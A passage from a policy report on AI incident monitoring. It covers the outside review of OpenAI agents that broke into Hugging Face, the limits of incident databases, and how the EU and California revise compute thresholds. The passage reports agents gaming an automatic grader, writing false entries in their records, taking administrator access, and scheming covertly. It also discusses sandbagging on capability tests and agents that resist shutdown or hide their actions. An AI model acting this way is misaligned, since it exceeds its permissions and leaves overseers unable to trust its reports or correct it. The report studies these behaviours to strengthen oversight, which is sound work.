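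Victims can usually describe the damage, but they may not know whose agent caused it. Hugging Face knew it was dealing with an AI system but didn't know which model. If the agents had carried a reliable mark of origin, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI by 13 July, a week before OpenAI worked it out. However, a mark that an agent can remove would be of little use in the worst cases. A reporting centre that accepts incomplete reports from victims and asks all the leading developers to check their records might identify the developer almost as quickly.

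### The outside investigation

METR and Redwood's review gave independent researchers their first close look at the incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether the company had investigated and fixed the problem properly. OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had left their first message on 12 May and were still active on its internal systems on 19 July. The investigators could therefore examine 18 of those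 69 days, and almost all their records came from the last seven days of the chosen period.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have this worry, because access would not depend on a company's invitation.

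Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures. He wanted to know what the company knew and when. OpenAI's own report covers the missed warnings, but METR had no mandate to check that account and didn't see it before publication. Members of Congress had also asked OpenAI for important records, with little success.

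Even with these restrictions, the review changed both the number of agents involved and the explanation for the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR found that they already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked, so that they could make their results look legitimate. A developer that only hid the answers better would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack.

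More time and data also improved the findings. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records of individual agents' work. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' plan, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work. A two-day visit, as originally planned, would have produced a less accurate report.

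A fuller investigation would need access to training data to find out how often similar behaviour had occurred before. According to The Decoder, METR also suggested removing parts of the data and training again to see which parts had caused the behaviour. Retraining a large model could be expensive, so a regulator might reserve this for the most serious incidents or start with smaller models.

### Preserving the evidence

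A rule on preserving evidence should require anyone repairing a system after an incident to copy it first, even if the incident looks like an ordinary outage. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal system in early July, it cleared the agents' message board as a side effect, which made the incident harder to investigate. Some traces survived elsewhere, since the company could still date the first message.

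By the time OpenAI copied the second message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way but can't rule it out. METR also found false entries in about 7% of the agents' records, though these were small and easy to spot. Developers should therefore record agents' actions as they happen, in separate storage that the agents can't edit. The voluntary US guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs.

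Records also need enough detail to be useful. The ones METR received gave approximate start and end times for each agent's work but not for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the sequence. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. That was enough to establish what happened in general, but the missing activity could matter if a regulator needed to prove when a particular agent crossed a particular limit.

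Finally, the developer should keep the model itself. After the incident, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR couldn't question the model or repeat the test with different instructions. A preservation rule could require the developer to keep an encrypted copy and let approved investigators run it on computers with no physical connection to the internet.

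## Reading incident reports for signs of a capability shift

Few incidents will get an investigation like the one at OpenAI. Most will reach a regulator as short reports, and the easiest thing to do with short reports is to count them. But a rising count is not by itself evidence that AI systems can do more than before, because it depends on four things at once:

reports = use × incidents per unit of use × chance of detection × chance of reporting

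Suppose reports about AI agents rise from 40 to 100 in a year, while the time agents spend working rises from 1 million to 4 million hours. Although there are more reports, the rate has fallen from 40 to 25 per million agent-hours.

That comparison assumes that companies detect and report the same share of incidents in both years. Suppose they always report half of the incidents they detect, and they detect 20% of all incidents in the first year. The 40 reports then represent 400 incidents, or 400 per million agent-hours. The table shows what the second year's 100 reports would imply at different detection rates.

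| Share detected in the second year | Incidents behind the 100 reports | Incidents per million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 | 125 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 250 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 500 |

If detection improves to 40%, the true incident rate per hour has fallen much further than the reported rate. If detection drops to 10%, perhaps because staff have four times as much activity to watch, the true rate has risen by a quarter even though reports per hour have fallen. A developer can estimate its own detection rate by planting artificial incidents. If staff find 20 of 50, they probably catch about 40% of real ones, though real incidents may be harder to spot.

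Use is difficult to measure too. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* points out that no major regulator has a method for turning counts of AI-related harm into rates. In a hospital, the denominator could be every output a model produces or only those a doctor sees. For agents, it could be hours, tasks or actions. If agents start to work twice as fast, incidents per hour could double while incidents per action stay the same.

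In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate changes in use from changes in harm. They estimated that American users had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a fall from 60% to about 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in a public incident database rose from 2 to 12. A regulator who saw only the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user.

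The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers put the probability at only 59% that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

Sampling can avoid some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines a set of coding sessions without waiting for anyone to report them. It finds severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions. Each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so the results can't show which model is worst.

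Another check is to compare the growth in incidents with the growth in attention to them. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a search of conversations shared on X, which found 698 cases of apparent scheming, where an AI system covertly worked against its user. Cases increased 4.9× over about six months, while online discussion of scheming grew 1.7×. Extra attention probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but greater use of agents might.

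Even an accurate incident rate would measure only how often things go wrong. Better safeguards could lower that rate while models became far more capable.

### What the main collections contain

Companies rarely publicise their own incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Researchers therefore rely mostly on public collections.

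Members of the public submit cases to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules for including them. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gathers cases from the news automatically. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that classifies AIID's entries. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers only agents that knowingly acted against their users' intentions.

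| Collection | How cases enter | What it leaves out | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | People submit news articles and other documents, which editors review | Most failures inside tests, demonstrations without harm, and events that a built-in safeguard stopped | Entry numbers up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Language models sort news stories | Anything its news sources don't cover | About 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |
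| MIT tracker | Language models classify AIID's entries | Everything missing from AIID | 1,600 incidents |
| METR collection | METR selects cases from its own tests, company documents and private reports | Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and less interesting cases of cheating | 44 incidents |

AIID's editors ask whether there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. These rules suit a record of harm, but they exclude much of what a regulator needs when looking for new capabilities. For example, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how testers used an email with hidden instructions to make Microsoft's Copilot agent reveal a user's private information. AIID would normally classify this as an "issue", not an incident, because nobody used the method to do harm.

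AIID's growth also depends on its editors and a small group of contributors. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named people had supplied 84% of its submissions by spring 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026. The next roundup has 109, and the one for May to July has 148, a 36% increase. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, where Atherton had decided to look for older cases that the international press had missed. Without those 15, the increase is 22%. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to Booth's (2026) report in *TIME* that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

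The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem, since almost nobody reviews its entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related stories into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news, and add about 30 entries a day. The total was about 18,935 in mid-November, which fits that pace.

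Many of these entries are not useful records of separate events. In early December, the hazards included a speech by the head of MI6 about the dangers of AI and Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. The monitor also groups articles for only four days, so later coverage of the same event may become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American self-harm cases in 2025, they found 77 matches but only three separate cases involving individuals. Allmendinger and colleagues combined the monitor with AIID and a third collection. After they removed duplicates and stories without actual harm, 9,001 incidents remained, less than half the monitor's current total.

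The OECD tries to correct for growing press interest by dividing the number of incidents by all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that this share was stable while the number of incidents rose, and the monitor's page now describes the share as falling. The share is a better measure than a raw count, but the amount of AI news is a poor proxy for how much AI is used. More stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share even if AI were no safer. Journalists also move between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the stories into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is growing while others get relatively less.

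MIT's tracker adds labels to AIID's cases, such as the cause and severity of the harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that when two experts independently rated ten incidents, their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. MIT also plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model, which could itself cause an apparent jump in severity.

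METR's collection has only 44 incidents but is much more informative about capability. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR grades how far each agent exceeded its task, partly by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But 21 of the incidents come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, which reflects Anthropic's openness more than how its models compare with others.

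A standard form would make reports easier to combine. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes one for the OECD with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory items include a description, the type of harm and its severity. The system's name and version, its level of autonomy and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional, although an investigator of new capabilities would need these most. The framework lets countries make more items mandatory, and they could sensibly start with these three.

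### Estimating what no list contains

Two incomplete lists can give an idea of how many incidents are missing from both. Epidemiologists call the method capture–recapture, because ecologists first used it to count animals. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 20 appear on both. The second list contains a third of the incidents on the first. If it also contains a third of all the others, its 50 incidents are a third of the total:

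total ≈ (60 × 50) / 20 = 150

The lists have 90 different incidents between them, so about 60 are missing from both. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version of the formula with a correction for small samples. For these lists, the corrected formula gives an estimated total of 147 incidents, with a 95% interval of roughly 109 to 186.

The method assumes that both lists cover the same fixed set of cases, that researchers can match cases reliably, that every case is equally likely to appear on a given list, and that the lists are independent. AI incidents fit these assumptions badly. Wei and Heim found no consensus in 2025 on the definition of an AI incident, so two lists may not cover the same kind of event.

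The biggest problem is that the two lists are not independent. AIID and the OECD's monitor both depend mainly on the news, so an incident that makes headlines has a good chance of appearing on both, while one that no journalist hears about will probably appear on neither. The lists therefore overlap more than independent lists would, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low. In the example, 150 would be an estimate of only the incidents that reached the news. If journalists covered a third of all incidents, the true total would be 450.

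Comparing AIID with MIT's tracker would be even worse. Every case in the tracker comes from AIID, so the formula would give zero as the number of cases AIID had missed.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that researchers with only two lists can't directly test whether the lists are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. Researchers can also merge lists that depend on each other. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* combines two closely linked official sources and compares the result with church records. A regulator could similarly merge the news-based collections, then compare the result with confidential reports from developers and complaints from affected companies.

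Reporting rules can also make lists overlap too little. If developers didn't have to report incidents that a victim had already reported, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would be too high.

A company might use the same method on its own records. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for estimating which of an agent's actions are missing from several incomplete logs, though it uses only synthetic data.

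### What a single incident can show

An analyst has to define a harm before counting it, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm. Reading individual reports can reveal them, because one well-documented case is enough to show that an AI system can do something, even if such cases are rare.

The clearest signal of a capability shift is an event of a new kind, such as the coordination among OpenAI's agents in July. An incident may also involve a task that testers had judged to be beyond the model. Testers who see no successes in 50 attempts can't conclude that a model is incapable of a task. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, they will almost certainly see no successes, while a million attempts in ordinary use will produce about 100. Incidents are therefore a useful check on tests, but a first success may come from greater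 use rather than a better model.

If one company's agents start to falsify their results, the cause is probably something in that company's training. But if agents from four companies do it within a few months, investigators should look for a shared training method or a general rise in ability. They should also check whether the companies used the same test environment, which might have had a flaw that made cheating easy.

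### Sending reports to technical testing

A regulator needs a quick way to pick out these reports and find out what they mean. One procedure would be:

1. Merge reports about the same event. Record the model and version, its tools, how much a person helped, and how long the task would take an expert. Ask the developer for anything missing.
2. Check whether the event is the first of its kind, whether tests had rated the task out of reach, and whether another developer has had the same failure. If any answer is yes, pass the report to a technical reviewer.
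3. Look for an ordinary explanation, such as a stolen password, an unprotected system or a person who did the hardest part.
4. If there is none, have a laboratory repeat the task in a sealed environment with the model involved, its predecessor and a leading open-weight model.
5. Send the result to an official who can act on it, and update the list of tasks that models are thought unable to do.

Severity doesn't matter in the second step. An agent that does something remarkable but harmless may reveal more about a capability shift than a costly fraud committed with familiar tools. A severity cutoff would also be unreliable if expert reviewers agree as little as MIT's did. The step requires a dated list of tasks that current tests indicate AI systems can't do, because without one, reviewers may decide after an event that they had expected it.

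The workload should be manageable. At 30 entries a day, the OECD's monitor produces about 11,000 a year, most of which have nothing to do with new capabilities. If 2% of them passed a first reading, a technical reviewer would get about four a week.

The comparison between models in the fourth step helps to separate a capability shift from other explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
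|---|---|---|
| The new model succeeds and its predecessor fails | The new model is more capable | Test related tasks and raise an alert |
| Both models succeed | Greater use exposed an existing ability | Correct the earlier tests |
| The model succeeds only with certain tools or much more inference compute | The gain comes from the software or computing around the model | Try the same set-up with other models |
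| The open-weight model also succeeds | The ability is already widely available | Warn the people who may need to defend against it |
| No model succeeds | Luck, human help or missing details | Ask for complete records and try again |

Laboratories need to run enough attempts for a lack of successes to be meaningful. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, 20 attempts have only a 64% chance of producing at least one success, while 60 attempts have a 95% chance.

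A regulator can test whether a model is capable of what it did in an incident before investigators have explained why it did it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and which training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower investigations to establish the basic facts sooner. The regulator could start the capability test once it has those facts.

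### Whether incidents come too late

Incident reports may arrive too late for the gravest risks, and no triage procedure can fix this. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first report of that ability will come after the disaster has happened.

Many disasters would require several abilities, which may first appear separately in near misses or inside laboratories. For example, METR compared the incidents in its collection with what agents would need to set up a "minimal rogue deployment", in which they would run without their developer's permission. Some incidents came close to the necessary severity, but the agents appeared far from able to keep such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR could therefore judge how far away a serious danger was before it happened.

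Public incident collections contain little evidence of failures before a system's release. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies only 2% of its incidents as pre-release, and the AI Incident Database's rules exclude most failures in testing. To get this evidence, regulators would need confidential reports from developers about tests and internal use.

Incident reports also give weaker warning of deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report their failures. Someone who fails to make a pathogen with a model's help won't report it either. The developer of a closed model might notice the attempt in its records, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't. For biological weapons in particular, tests before release give much better warning than incidents.

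Agents that learn to hide their actions could weaken the reply further, because detection would get worse as capability improved. None of the agents in METR's 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. If reports drop after a new model's release, a regulator should ask the developer to plant a fresh set of artificial incidents before concluding that the model is safer.

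## Turning signals into changes in the rules

When tests confirm that a model below a compute threshold is dangerous, a regulator has to decide whether to move the threshold, and there are usually reasons both to raise and to lower it. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that are far from the most advanced, and raising it would reduce the work this creates for developers and the regulator. But as methods improve, dangerous abilities appear in models below the threshold, so the regulator may need to lower it to cover them.

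Heim and Koessler point out that algorithmic improvements can support either raising or lowering a compute threshold. If a regulator lowers the threshold in step with algorithmic efficiency, it keeps covering the same capabilities, but it also covers startups and university groups that can now reach them. Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 FLOP without changing what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do, so it is only a reason to raise the threshold. The EU AI Act lists both algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" as grounds for an amendment, and Heim and Koessler think the inclusion of hardware may reflect a misunderstanding. They also treat the rate of algorithmic efficiency gains as the fastest rate at which a threshold might need to fall. If society gets better at stopping attacks, a given capability becomes less dangerous, and the threshold can fall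 more slowly or even rise.

### What each threshold would cover in 2030

The next table projects both effects from January 2027 to January 2030. It starts from Epoch AI's median projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP and assumes that a threshold ten times lower covers three times as many models. With compute growing 4.6× a year, this assumption gives about 270 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2030, fairly close to Epoch's figure of 235. The table also shows how much compute another developer would need to match the capability of GPT-6 Astra, its example, after three more years of better methods. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

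| Compute growth a year | Efficiency gain a year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Compute needed to match GPT-6 Astra | Thresholds that would cover the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 900 | 300 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 only |
| 5× | 10× | 900 | 300 | 9.4 × 10^23 | Neither |
| 2× | 3× | 240 | 80 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 only |
| 2× | 10× | 240 | 80 | 9.4 × 10^23 | Neither |

Capabilities that need less compute fall below the thresholds sooner. At the lower efficiency gain, one that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2027 would take only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, so neither threshold would cover it.

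With fast compute growth, the EU would have to raise its threshold to about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP to keep the number of covered models at the 2027 level of about 90. With a high efficiency gain, it would have to lower the threshold below 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP to cover a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. These figures differ by a factor of more than 1,300, so no single threshold could achieve both aims. If compute growth is slow and the efficiency gain is low, a threshold just below 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be a possible compromise, covering a model that capable and about 130 models in total.

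### The case for and against thresholds

In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that fixed compute thresholds were likely to fail, because compute is a poor proxy for risk and any number would soon be outdated. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about what thresholds can do and misdescribed the laws that use them. They defend compute only as a first filter, which regulators should update regularly and combine with other tests.

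Heim and Koessler thought that refinement after pre-training was unlikely to improve a model as much as several generations of compute growth would. Reasoning training later produced very large gains on science and mathematics problems, probably with less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but capabilities began improving roughly twice as fast during 2024.

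Hooker's prediction about obsolescence looks better. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with no more than 10^26 FLOP, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro came in just under the EU threshold. But compute still has some use as a filter. The best open models below 10^25 FLOP still trailed the leading closed models by months, and the most serious incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which regulators would have noticed under any sensible compute threshold.

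Hooker's criticism is strongest against thresholds that governments don't revise, and so far they haven't revised any. President Biden's order required the commerce secretary to update its figure regularly, but President Trump revoked the order before that happened. The EU's figure dates from 2023. Heim and Koessler's defence depends on such updates, so in practice their flexible filter has worked like the fixed threshold that Hooker attacked. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, which draws on a workshop, takes the middle position that compute thresholds could help define frontier AI but are unlikely to be a complete solution.

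### Alternatives to a fixed number

Two hypothetical models show how the main alternatives differ. A large company trains Model A with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but it is weaker than last year's best model. A startup trains Model B with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it matches the best models at finding software flaws.

| Rule | Covers Model A? | Covers Model B? | Can the developer tell before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
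| Compute threshold with periodic revision | Yes, unless the threshold rises above 2 × 10^26 | Only if the threshold falls below 8 × 10^24 | Yes, until the next revision |
| A tenth of the largest known run | Yes | No | Not always, because a competitor's run can move the threshold |
| Capability test | No | Yes | No |
| Developer's size or spending | Yes | No | Yes |
| Designation case by case | Only if the regulator chooses | Yes, once someone notices it | No |

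Revising compute thresholds periodically would require the smallest change to existing laws. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. How often a regulator needs to revise a threshold depends on how fast efficiency improves. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling time of 16 months. At that rate, a threshold would be off by a factor of 1.7 after a year. At Epoch AI's best guess of the rate, it would be off by a factor of ten. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether an update is necessary.

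A law could instead lower the threshold automatically each year. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act has no formula for this. That is probably for the best, because Epoch's 80% range for the yearly gain runs from 2× to 50×. Over three years, a formula could lower the threshold by a factor of 8 to 125,000, depending on which figure lawmakers picked.

Heim and Koessler describe another automatic rule, which would set the threshold at the compute used in the largest training run, or at a tenth of it. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest known run, a tenth is 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the American threshold. The rule suits the EU's aim of covering the most advanced models. But if one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 5 × 10^26, and the duties attached to Model A would end even though it was no safer. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest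 run, which the developer may keep secret.

Capability tests measure something much closer to danger. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research centre published, proposes combining scores on several public benchmarks into one measure. It weights them using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. But a combined score can hide a specialised danger like Model B's, and public tests soon become too easy. Heim and Koessler add that developers, or deceptive models, could deliberately do badly on a test to avoid the duties that a high score would trigger.

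Rules based on spending are easier to apply. Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill that would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. An early version of New York's law also used training costs. However, a fixed sum buys about 35% more computing every year, so a spending threshold works like a compute threshold that rises at the same rate, while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), it is also unsettled which activities developers should count.

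An advantage of rules based on a company's size is that they can cover everything the company builds, including a prototype it never intends to release, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The number of users is another possible criterion. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study in which the Commission's research centre favours it. A failure in a widely used model could affect millions of people, so wide use is a good reason to look at a model. The criterion would not help with a model that a single criminal group runs on its own machines.

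Combining these rules is better than using any one of them alone. Compute can remain the first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Capability tests can then determine which models need strict safeguards, and regulators can designate the few dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold.

### How the EU can change its rules

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators for judging whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It would do this by delegated act, which lets it change limited parts of a law without a new legislative process. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend that period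 by another three.

Designation changes the status of one model without changing the threshold. The Commission can designate a model without a qualified alert, and an alert does not oblige it to act. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the compute used, the kinds of input and output, capabilities, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

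The Act's wording may limit these powers. Caputo points out that they apply to "models", while AI systems and agents may become important sources of risk. If new software around an old model created a dangerous capability, the Commission would have to argue that the model itself now had that capability.

The Commission can also reduce the burden without raising the threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of that part of the EU's Code of Practice. They wrote that part assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but noted estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. Besides a new threshold, they suggested capability-based criteria, published enforcement priorities, and a fast, reliable way for providers to contest the presumption. The last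 may be the most useful, because quickly exempting ordinary models would let the EU keep a fairly low threshold.

The Commission has discussed a new threshold for more than a year without adopting one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the presumption.

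In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. That order could be unfortunate, because if the threshold were raised, the Commission would depend more on those criteria to deal with models below it. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and there has been no public sign of a change since.

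### The scientific panel

The AI Act's scientific panel is the EU's main source of independent technical warnings. The Commission appointed its members only in June 2026, in a personal capacity. After a special meeting on 9 October, they contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment.

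Asking for all the cases was a good choice, because a regulator that asks only about the famous ones can't calculate a rate or see whether the same failure recurs. But answers from two companies can't show whether other developers have had similar incidents.

On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and discussed what to work on in areas including cyber risk, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert. To issue one quickly, the panel would need agreed standards of evidence and access to a laboratory before a dangerous model appeared.

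### California's yearly review

California's process is more regular than the EU's but has less legal force. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first contains the compute threshold and the last contains the revenue test. The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which does not have to act on them.

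According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation, but lawmakers replaced that power with recommendations. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a recommendation in the first report would probably not change the threshold before 2028. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability could fall by a factor of three to ten.

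The statute also steers the department towards definitions based on compute. The department must aim for definitions that are simple to apply, that developers can use before training, and that outsiders can verify. A capability test meets none of these criteria well. The department must also consider international standards and follow a federal definition if one exists and fits the law's purposes.

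The first review may rest partly on old evidence, because the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments only until the end of May 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The department can still consider the incident, since the statute requires it to assess recent developments. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, lists the January deadline but no completed report. The Legislature may also reopen the law for other reasons. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

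### A decision procedure

A regulator can avoid debating every new signal by deciding in advance how it will respond. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* warns that decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds. The forum is an industry body writing about developers' own safety plans, but the same is true of governments.

The evidence needed for a decision depends on the cost of being wrong. If p is the probability that a signal is real, L is the loss from ignoring a real one and C is the cost of acting on a false one, acting makes sense when

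p > C / (C + L)

As an illustration with invented costs, testing a model costs €200,000 and missing a dangerous one costs €20 million, so testing is worthwhile if the chance that the signal is real is above about 1%. An unnecessary rule change costs companies €50 million and failing to make a necessary one costs €100 million, so the regulator should be more than 33% sure that a change is needed before making it. In the earlier example of research scanning, 23% of first alerts were right, as were 73% of those confirmed by a second test. A first alert would therefore justify testing but not a rule change, and a confirmed alert would justify both.

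A regulator could agree on triggers like these:

| Signal | Start testing when | Propose a rule change when |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A model below the threshold completes a task on the list of those thought out of reach | Laboratories reproduce the result with models from two developers within a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | A model matches an older one at a dangerous skill with a tenth of the compute | Independent tests confirm this for two developers within a year |
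| Open-weight models | An open model below the threshold matches a closed one that needed special safeguards | Tests confirm the match and show that users can remove the open model's safeguards |
| Number of models covered | Developers notify more models in a year than staff can examine | Tests of 60 of the least advanced covered models find no dangerous ability |

The last row is a trigger for raising the threshold. If 5% of those models were dangerous, a random sample of 60 would include at least one dangerous model about 95% of the time, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that the threshold was too low. The regulator needs this trigger too, because a procedure that could only lower the threshold would eventually cover more models than anyone could supervise. The Commission may soon have another source of evidence in the industry-wide forecasts it is considering, which would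 include computing capacity, algorithmic efficiency and data availability, according to Digital Watch.

One named official should decide whether a trigger has been met. In the EU this could be the head of the AI Office, who would order tests and recommend a designation or delegated act to the Commission. Reasonable deadlines might be 5 working days to start testing, 30 days for results and 21 days for a decision. If the official decides not to act, they should publish the reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

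The procedure must also specify what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework under which developers could release a model if government testers had not finished in time. A testing requirement with this exception fails when testers lack the capacity to meet the deadline. A regulator could instead keep light duties in place, such as answering questions and preserving records, until it reaches a decision.

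Every measure should also have an expiry date. A designation could end after 12 months and a new benchmark after 18, unless fresh tests support renewing them. Without expiry dates, old rules will accumulate, because removing a duty rarely seems urgent to anyone except the company subject to it.

### An invented case

On 1 March 2027, a small European company releases an open-weight model called Kestrel. Its training used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. On 9 March, a software firm reports that an agent running on Kestrel found an unknown flaw in the firm's backup system and used it to break in without human help. The AI Office lists this task among those thought to be beyond models below the threshold, so the report triggers testing.

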